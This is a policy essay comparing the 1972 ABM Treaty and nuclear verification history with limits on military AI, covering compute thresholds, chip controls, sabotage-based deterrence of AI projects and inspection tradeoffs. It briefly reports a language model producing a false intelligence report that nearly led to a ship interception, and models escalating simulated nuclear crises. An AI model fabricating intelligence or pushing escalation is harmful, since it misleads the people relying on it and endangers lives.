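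Private ownership particularly weakens the lesson from 1969 that senators can threaten a weapons program by opposing its funding. Congress paid for Safeguard, but private investors pay for the most capable AI models, so a vote against military spending would not stop companies from building them. Congress still pays for the weapons and targeting software that use these models, and advocates can try to influence votes on that spending. Governments can also bind companies by law, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

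### Uranium and chips

Building a hundred nuclear bombs takes about a hundred times as much uranium or plutonium as building one. But once a company has trained an AI model, the company or anyone who steals the model can make a hundred copies for almost nothing. Lamberth and Scharre cite LLaMA, a language model that leaked onto an internet forum even though its developer, Meta, had tried to restrict access. Treaties that cap the number of weapons or prevent their spread are therefore poor models for controlling software.

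Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and few companies can make such chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens the chips to uranium. The nuclear practice of controlling the scarce ingredient could therefore carry over to AI. One way to apply it is a compute threshold, meaning a limit or reporting duty triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model.

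A fixed threshold for training computation would become less useful every year, though. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 units to train today would take about 63 in three years, and a threshold of 1,000 would no longer cover it. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more universities and ordinary businesses.

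Running a trained model also takes much less computing power than training it, so controls on chips are less effective once a model has leaked. They would still be of some use, because an armed force would need a great many chips to run thousands of copies at once.

A country that relies on its rivals' lack of chips could underestimate how quickly they can catch up, as happened with nuclear weapons. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) recalls that President Truman and many of his aides expected the Soviet Union to need decades to build a bomb. The Soviets tested one in 1949. China later built its own despite export controls.

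### Slow and fast change

The talks that produced the ABM Treaty lasted thirty months, from November 1969 to May 1972. If AI kept improving at the rate in Lamberth and Scharre's example, the computation needed for a given result would fall about tenfold in that time. The Pentagon's January memorandum calls for systems whose components can be replaced "at commercial velocity". By the time negotiators agreed on a definition of a dangerous system, armed forces could easily have moved on to a different system. This is a good reason not to imitate the treaty's most precise provisions, such as its numerical limit on radars.

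But missile technology changed too. The United States began putting several warheads on each missile during the talks, and by the 1980s the American and Soviet governments were arguing about lasers. The ABM Treaty's consultative commission gave officials a place to settle new cases, and a treaty on AI would need such a body even more.

Negotiators can also define a weapon by its purpose. The ban on blinding lasers covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power, so more powerful lasers have not made it obsolete. But a weapon's purpose is harder to prove than its power.

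### Visible destruction and disputed risks

Everyone could see what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI has had no such demonstration. In the CyberScoop article, Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who was then on OpenAI's board, noted that major treaties tend to follow catastrophes and asked whether governments could reach one without a catastrophe first.

The military dangers have since become less hypothetical. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the American armed forces circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and the armed forces were already planning to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence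 report*. Officials found the error shortly before the operation was due (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

Biddle complains that the public paid much less attention to this than to the possibility of AI deliberately exterminating humanity. Building support for a limit is hard when people disagree about which danger it should address.

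Still, this difference matters less for the ABM Treaty than for nuclear arms control in general. People had learned to fear nuclear weapons from Hiroshima, but nobody had seen a missile defence cause a war. The case for limiting missile defences rested on an argument about what frightened leaders might do. American and Soviet officials came to accept that argument, or at least to use it, without a disaster to prove it. Advocates of limits on military AI can therefore make their case without waiting for a disaster, but their argument needs to be as clear as that one.

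### When inspectors can't tell, or can't be allowed to look

Vaynman and Volpe, who call AI a "dead zone" for arms control, give the most systematic account of how technology affects agreements. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they don't think dual use alone can explain why states manage to control some weapons and not others. They describe each technology along two dimensions.

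Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from its civilian form. It depends on how similar the two forms look, how much their production overlaps, where armed forces deploy the military form, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. When the two forms are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating.

Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, a close inspection reveals more sensitive information. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check for one banned model might learn the weaknesses of every other drone made there, along with the company's trade secrets.

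Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be easiest when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart. States can also manage when only one of these conditions is met. Nuclear plants can make fuel for bombs as well as for power stations, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces. Warships belong to a much larger shipbuilding industry, but they look different from merchant ships, so rivals can count them from outside. In the "dead zone", where a technology has many uses and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than states can accept.

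They tested this on 24 technologies, and one case helps explain the agreements of 1972. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States could tell them apart by satellite and stopped asking for inspections. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to tell apart from civilian spacecraft, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

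| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Prospects for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | High: hardened, isolated and unlike space-launch sites | Low: one military mission | Good |
| ABM radars | Fairly low: similar radars give warning of attack or track satellites | Low: few sites and few uses | Fair, with rules on location and size |
| Biological agents | Low: microscopic, and research on vaccines uses much of the same equipment | Low in armed forces, high in medicine and industry | Poor if states insist on checking |
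| Autonomous drones | Low: many resemble civilian drones, and their autonomy is in software | High in both | Poor for limits on autonomy |
| Large training clusters | Mixed: easy to find, but their purpose is hard to see | High: the same chips serve companies and armed forces | Poor for limits on military training alone |

ABM radars fit the scheme imperfectly, because the difficulty was mostly telling one military use from another. A large data centre for training AI is easy to spot, but its chips might be training either a customer-service program or a targeting system. Inspectors who looked closely enough to find out which would see valuable secrets.

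States could avoid that problem by limiting all large training runs, civilian and military alike, because they need to tell the two apart only if a treaty allows the civilian ones. But this would restrict a technology that both countries want for their economies. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a narrower version of the same idea for drones. States could ban all small armed drones, rather than only the "smart" ones, which look the same as "dumb" ones. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which missiles had nuclear warheads.

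The evidence for a dead zone is limited. Only five of the technologies fall into it, and states reached an agreement on one of them, biological weapons, although the Biological Weapons Convention had serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and much of military AI is of that kind. Their forecast for AI therefore extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. The forecast is still plausible, because the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets doesn't depend on whether the technology is itself a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate the use of such technologies, but concede that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

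### Whether AI has a counterpart to mutual vulnerability

The ABM Treaty preserved a condition in which neither superpower could win a nuclear war. A country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to win, and to stay ahead permanently. This is the most serious difference, because it affects whether the leading country has a reason to want a treaty.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast in mathematical form. Suppose a country considering a surprise nuclear attack would gain V if it destroyed its rival's missiles and suffer damage D if it failed. Launching the attack costs I either way, and the chance of success is π. The attack breaks even when

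πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of 1,000 for D, 10 for I and 0.1 for π, victory would have to be worth 9,100 to justify an attack. If a missile defence raised π, the chance of success, to 0.9, victory would need to be worth only about 122. The ABM Treaty helped to keep π low. In the formula, a larger D also makes an attack harder to justify, which is why the horror of nuclear war encourages restraint.

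The paper argues that this restraint disappears in a race for artificial general intelligence. If a country's rival builds an AI that nobody can control, the country suffers the catastrophe whether or not it was also racing. If the rival's AI works as intended, the rival dominates, and the country has no equivalent of a surviving missile force to retaliate with. Waiting doesn't make the country safer in either case, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

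This conclusion assumes that the rival will race regardless, and that one country's restraint does nothing to lower the risk. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a race would encourage both countries to neglect safety. If restraint by one country makes the other slower or more careful, waiting reduces the risk somewhat, and an agreement could reduce it further.

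It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI would last. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a lasting "strategic monopoly". Other writers expect spies to steal any advantage soon, and James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks this uncertainty could support a modest bargain in which the United States and China warn each other of very large training runs. Each country might accept if it feared being surprised and did not expect a small lead to become permanent, but it would refuse if it were confident of gaining a permanent lead.

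Mutual uncertainty could therefore partly substitute for mutual vulnerability, but less reliably, because it ends once somebody is clearly winning. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were mutually vulnerable, and that the major powers have no comparable shared idea of "AI stability".

But most military AI is much less powerful than this. A country with inferior drones or targeting software still has its nuclear missiles, so mutual vulnerability continues. That vulnerability gives nuclear powers a reason to limit any AI that could undermine it, such as systems for tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers. Even if Fearon is right that such systems would fail, leaders who feared them might launch their missiles sooner in a crisis. The ABM Treaty's purpose applies most directly to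 these systems because limiting them would protect the same retaliatory forces that the treaty protected.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose making leading AI projects vulnerable instead. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that seemed likely to give it dominance. They could start with covert interference, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is credible because the projects are easy to damage. The data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

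The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM works differently. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, while under MAIM they threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison suggests that states would often carry out their threats under MAIM, whereas nuclear deterrence has failed if a state has to do so even once.

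Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter, because a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged. If sabotage would work 70 per cent of the time, a country that races still has a 30 per cent chance of success, compared with none if it stops. To make stopping worthwhile, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful if it slowed the race, forced the other country to spend money on protection and steered it away from the most dangerous methods.

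Rivals would also have to know when to act. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), threats of sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal's red lines are unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing one at AI systems conducting AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, answers that such systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years more likely. If Abecassis is right, a cautious government would attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

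*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also argues that retaliation would be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence and that victims might not know who had attacked them. These objections are weaker, because sabotage can stop a project without retaliation and without anyone knowing who did it. But an angry victim that doesn't know who attacked it might retaliate against the wrong country.

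States will also try to make their projects harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, MAIM would depend solely on threats of missile strikes and be dangerously unstable. American policy might well move in this direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges the United States to deter theft and sabotage of its AI, for example with sanctions, and calls the lack of a strategy for this a significant gap.

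Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone calls it MAIM, so they should agree on rules that make sabotage less dangerous. The simplest form of MAIM is pure deterrence and needs no treaty, but they say more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. They also advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This resembles the bargain in the 1972 ABM Treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues draw the same analogy.

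The analogy between the ABM Treaty and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) fails when we compare what each side leaves exposed. Under the treaty, both countries left their cities open to attack but could expect to keep them as long as neither started a war. A country that accepted MAIM would leave its AI project open to attack by rivals who had announced that they would destroy it if it came close to succeeding. The project would probably also be more exposed to criminals and to countries outside the agreement.

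### Air defences and accidents

Nuclear arms control was more complicated than the usual contrast with military AI suggests. Missile silos were easy to identify, but the ABM Treaty dealt with defences, and anti-aircraft missiles resembled the interceptors it limited. American intelligence agencies spent much of the 1960s arguing over whether a Soviet network first noticed near Tallinn was meant to stop ballistic missiles or, as it turned out, bombers. The treaty allowed unlimited air defences, but because appearance did not settle what a system was for, it had rules on what they could do and how they were tested. A treaty on military AI would often need similar rules on capabilities and testing.

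Both technologies are also vulnerable to "normal accidents," the subject of Maas's third lesson. These accidents come from unforeseen interactions between a system's parts, and they are hardest to stop when the parts are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards don't always help, because they add parts that can interact too. In November 1979, for example, a training program that simulated a Soviet missile attack got into the live American warning system. Officers prepared for a real attack until radars and satellites showed that no missiles were coming.

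The false report about the Chinese ship was similar, because one system's error prompted preparations elsewhere before anyone had checked it. The problem might equally have been an analyst trusting a tool too much, which better training could prevent. Either way, a person was in charge at each stage, which supports Maas's doubts about human control as a safeguard. The armed forces did catch the error, but they had more time than they would have had if missiles were due to land in half an hour.

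AI could also give bad advice while working as designed. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The opposing model backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and more often it escalated. This isn't a forecast, because real governments would not let two chatbots run a crisis, but leaders who relied on such models for advice might worsen a crisis with threats meant to end it.

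Lessons from nuclear accidents are easier to apply to military AI than the ABM Treaty's limits, because states can work together to prevent an accidental war without having parity or a way to count weapons. In September 1971, during the ABM talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Governments could promise similar warnings about AI failures, but they would have to notice the failures first. That may be harder than noticing the loss of a nuclear bomb, because a failing AI system can appear to be working normally.

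### The military uses most like a controllable weapon

A weapon is easier to control if rivals can see it and it has little civilian use. States must also be able to do without it. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had limited a technology that they considered very important for their security and for which they had no military substitute. The ABM Treaty fits this pattern because both superpowers could rely on retaliation instead of defence.

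Software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets is the least like such a weapon. It runs on the same kinds of models businesses use, it has great military value, and outsiders can't see how an army uses it. Small armed drones are better suited to a treaty in one respect, because a ban on all of them would not depend on their software. But armies in Ukraine and elsewhere now rely heavily on them, and few would give them up.

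Putting AI in charge of nuclear launches has almost the opposite qualities. It has no civilian version, human officers can do the job, and every nuclear power has reason to fear a mistake by a rival's machine. Governments could promise to keep the decision in human hands without giving up much, but rivals couldn't see whether they had kept the promise. Rendall and colleagues also note that automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a promise would therefore be most dependable between states that were already confident they could retaliate.

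Large autonomous ships and submarines are the military AI systems that most resemble the weapons the ABM Treaty limited. Unlike most military AI, they are physical objects that negotiators could define and count. They take time to build, rivals can often see them in port, and crewed vessels can do similar work. The resemblance is strongest for those built to hunt missile submarines, which, like missile defences, might threaten an enemy's ability to retaliate. States could limit the number and size of autonomous vessels, or agree on how they must behave near other ships. Lamberth and Scharre consider rules on behaviour feasible because other navies can observe it. However, a software update could change that behaviour overnight, civilian survey craft use some of the same technology, and navies may value submarine hunting too much to limit it.

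## Verification: a method that may transfer where the bargain does not

A government could reject the ABM Treaty as a model for limiting AI and still learn from how nuclear rivals handled verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties keep an agreement. Some writers therefore look to nuclear history for concepts, warnings and methods, without either copying its treaties or dismissing the comparison as misleading. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", because rivals in AI may lack the superpowers' reasons for restraint, but their inspectors would face many of the problems that nuclear inspectors faced.

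### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English that combined nuclear terms with AI, then found more through their reference lists. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. Others deal with strategy between rival powers or with international institutions and agreements. A newer group looks at safety regulation within countries, for which nuclear power stations are a better guide than nuclear weapons.

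Several of these works reach useful conclusions without assuming that AI resembles a bomb. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of an arms race and a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety and found that more complex safety technologies required more trust between the two sides, because sharing them could expose sensitive information. The same difficulty could arise with any complex technology that rivals want to keep secret.

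The review has limits as evidence about military AI. Hatz left out works that argue for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons, so much of the debate about autonomous weapons is missing. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations, so scholars who found no lessons in nuclear history were less likely to appear, and the comparison may look more productive than it is. And a count of proposals can't show which would work. Testing the intermediate position requires looking closely at one method, and verification is the obvious choice because Hatz found it to be a dominant theme in the works on institutions and agreements.

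### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Two rivals who both build more weapons often end up roughly where they began, but poorer, so an agreement not to build would leave both better off. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch any cheating. With monitoring that good, a state could safely make an agreement even with a hostile government, which weakens the argument that arms control works only between friends.

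Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that the access needed to verify an agreement reveals more than whether a country is complying. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore make cheating risky enough to deter it, without teaching the monitoring country so much that attacking or arming becomes more attractive than keeping the agreement.

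A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can conflict. Country B is thinking of secretly building a banned weapon. Each year of trying costs B 2 units and has a 10 per cent chance of success, which would leave B 100 units better off than having no agreement. The expected gain from a year of cheating is

0.10 × 100 − 2 = 8.

Keeping the agreement is worth 20 units to B. B loses that if the weapon succeeds, since everyone then knows about it, or if country A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. If A's chance of detecting such an attempt is p, B's expected loss is

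(0.10 + 0.90p) × 20.

B gains nothing by cheating once this loss reaches 8, which happens when p is about 33 per cent. If A's satellites and spies already give it that chance of catching B, the two countries need no inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in. Suppose B can safely allow enough access to raise A's chance to 60 per cent, but anything more would show A how to win a war. An agreement is then possible, because any level of access that puts A's chance between 33 and 60 per cent will do.

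If the weapon is worth 200 units instead of 100, the expected gain from cheating rises to 18, and A needs an 89 per cent chance of detection to deter it. B can't safely allow that much access, so there is no agreement, even though both countries would prefer one. Leaders who expect AI to decide future wars would be in this situation.

The ABM Treaty limited things that satellites could see, so its negotiators never had to decide how much of a missile base a foreign officer could walk through. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when satellites aren't enough. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections themselves. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while Washington was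 trying to overthrow him. Many American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. A country that refuses to open its AI data centres could likewise be protecting secrets unrelated to any violation.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles that satellites could easily miss because they were on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile plant, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type but revealed no technical details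 of the permitted ones. The agreement needed both this sensor and a change of mind among Soviet leaders, who had decided that their generals' secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence.

### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over inspections came in early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests. Analysts could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using seismometers, so a complete ban seemed to require visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

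Neither number followed from the science. As an invented example, suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. A single secret test would have a 6 per cent chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer and a 14 per cent chance under the American one. In practice, inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites, so both chances would be higher. But no calculation can show that one number is adequate and the other isn't, because adequacy depends on how much harm a secret test would do and how much a cheating government would fear exposure. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

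Soviet officials said that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage, and American analysts took the worry seriously. In an appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a top-secret American paper from 1963 in which the analysis was that Moscow's main concern was military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal new targets and make it easier for the United States to destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. If a country relied on a few surviving missiles to retaliate, an inspector who found their locations could threaten its ability to do so as much as a missile defence could.

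This fear explains why Moscow wanted few inspections, but hardly why the two sides couldn't settle on five. Four extra visits a year would not have exposed the Soviet arsenal or made a secret test impossible. Domestic politics probably mattered more at that point. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows how American opponents of a ban emphasised a way of muffling explosions that was possible in theory but difficult in practice. They could cite any remaining chance of undetected cheating as a reason to reject the whole treaty.

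The treaty that the two governments signed later in 1963 left out underground tests. Monitoring those tests became much easier afterwards. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations. The network has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Better instruments removed one objection to a test ban, but the treaty still hasn't entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

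### The case for preparing early

Mauricio Baker, who wrote *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes with "qualified optimism" that verifying rules on AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements, provided that states prepare early and the rules concern training on very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would account for the chips much as they do for uranium. Mechanisms built into the chips would record how their owners used them, for instance in a tamper-evident log.

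Baker's argument begins with the record of agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail. Until the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The agency discovered this only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Governments then gave it wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

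This record is less impressive than it sounds, because few states have tried to beat the stronger systems. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that appears to have pursued nuclear weapons while under the agency's wider powers, and of no attempt by either superpower to keep far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. Strong verification may have deterred cheating, or the states that accepted it may have had little intention of cheating anyway. Downs and colleagues found the same problem in records of compliance generally.

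The first of two preparations Baker recommends is research on how to make checks on chips affordable, resistant to tampering and able to protect the secrets of the chips' users. Nuclear inspectors found practical answers to similar problems. Under New START, for example, they counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the warheads' design.

The second preparation is a limited verification system that governments can extend when they are ready. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first inspected only research reactors and took years to cover all of a country's declared nuclear sites. The superpowers accepted inspections for medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Nuclear-armed states volunteered their commercial plants for inspection, which eased other countries' fears that the rules would put their own industries at a disadvantage. The United States and China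 might similarly have to offer to open their AI companies to inspection if they wanted other countries to join.

Research on the first preparation has advanced unevenly since 2023. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical mechanisms for feasibility. Cloud companies' billing records and ordinary electricity meters can already give a rough picture of large-scale computing. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to deceive it. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a company trained, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

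Verification can draw on more than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers, including equipment outside the chips and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Nuclear verification also combines sources. For example, inspectors visit declared sites, and intelligence agencies pass on tips about undeclared ones.

The second preparation has limited legal precedent. The European Union places extra duties on companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The United States required companies to report large training runs under an executive order of October 2023, which it revoked in January 2025. But Ansari points out that both rules relied on the companies' own figures. An international system would need someone else to check those figures.

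### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley shares some of this optimism about detecting large training runs. He considers a warning agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. But he objects that solving one verification problem can make another worse, whereas Baker mostly takes the problems one at a time and compares each with nuclear precedents.

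In the cycle Daley describes, a government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite this doubt and demand stricter proof. That proof requires more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying.

AI itself could speed this up. A monitor could use the same software that helps it find a hidden training run to draw conclusions from data that seemed harmless. Records of chip use might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, or how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government would also have to consider what its rival might extract with future software from data handed over today, so it might refuse access that it would have granted to a less capable monitor.

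In the negotiations that Coe and Vaynman studied, better technology generally made agreement easier. Satellites made it possible to limit missile launchers in 1972, and the INF sensor helped to settle the dispute over inspections. But countries could use satellites without anyone's permission, and the sensor was used only to settle one narrow question. A data centre's owner has to hand over its records, and they contain much more than an inspector needs. Daley's warning is therefore strongest for that kind of evidence and weaker for improved analysis of satellite photographs, which a country will carry out with or without a treaty. Daley also gives no example of talks that failed because monitoring had improved. In the 1963 talks, opponents exploited the limits of the instruments, which is only part of the cycle.

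Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Engineers would design the monitoring to show whether a country was complying while revealing as little else as possible, and the inspected country could check what information had left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks of this kind, but have not shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government. Daley also wants experts to test monitoring systems jointly before governments fix their positions, and to do so much faster than the two decades the seismologists needed.

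Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a neutral inspectorate that would report only whether a country was complying. Each side would have to believe that the other's spies couldn't penetrate it, and Iraq's experience gives them reason to doubt that. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements with each other more easily, because outsiders can already learn so much about them. That is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China.

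Baker and Daley both recommend technical work well before a treaty. Baker thinks this work could reduce the main difficulties to ones that states have handled before, while Daley expects it only to slow the cycle. The nuclear cases support Baker's view that states can accept intrusive checks, but no nuclear inspector carried a tool that could extract so much information from routine records.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

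A compute threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do, and recent estimates suggest it goes out of date faster than Lamberth and Scharre's figures for image recognition implied. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which means it halves in less than five months rather than nine.

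Suppose negotiators are worried about a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train on the day they sign a treaty. To leave a margin, they require states to declare every run above 10²⁶ operations, one-tenth of that amount. This is a realistic scale, since the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). After t years, the capability takes 10²⁷ ÷ 6ᵗ operations. That equals the threshold when

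6ᵗ = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years.

After a little over 15 months, a developer could train the system that worried the negotiators without declaring it or breaking any rule. Setting the threshold at one-hundredth of the original requirement would double that time to about 31 months, but it would also subject many more harmless training runs to inspection.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues derive it from three families of models, and their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, less directly, from the falling price of using AI models. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation anyone has yet needed to reach a given level of capability. This measure is the most relevant of the three to a treaty, because an agreement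 fails as soon as the most efficient developer gets below the threshold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | How long a tenfold margin lasts | How long a hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central figure | 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| Ho and colleagues, top of range | 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |
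| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

Small undeclared runs might improve more slowly than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and concluded that the most important advances help mainly in large runs. But a developer can now improve a finished model by letting it use more computation when it answers a question, which a threshold on training doesn't cover.

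The slow development of chip meters makes the problem worse. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take at least five and a half years to develop and put into wide use. Even at threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 420-fold in that time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example at the same rate, in which a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Monitors would have to cover small clusters of chips from the start or keep extending their monitoring to smaller ones.

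Governments could revise the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less computation. But the largest training runs keep growing, and some experts want to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A treaty meant to restrict a particular dangerous capability has to keep lowering its threshold, while one meant to give warning of the next record-breaking model can raise it and will be easier to maintain because it covers only a few companies. Daley's proposed agreement is closer to the second kind. He accepts that computation is only a warning sign, and that what states monitor will have to change with the technology.

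The ABM Treaty limited radars by their power multiplied by their antenna area, which was also a measurable stand-in for a capability. This limit aged much better because physics mostly determines how much power and antenna area a radar needs to detect a warhead at a given distance. Better signal processing could reduce that requirement somewhat, but not sixfold every year. The treaty also supported the limit with rules on where radars could be. A compute threshold would similarly need support from rules that don't depend on a number, such as a duty to declare the location of every large data centre.

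### From the data centre to the battlefield

Even a threshold that never went out of date would reveal little about how a weapon behaves. A drone can recognise vehicles using a small model trained with far less computation than any of these thresholds. An army can also take a large, openly trained model, adjust it with its own data and connect it to a weapon without another large training run. A setting unrelated to training may determine whether a person has to approve each attack. Many weapons also carry their own computers, so a data centre's records would not show what they did in battle.

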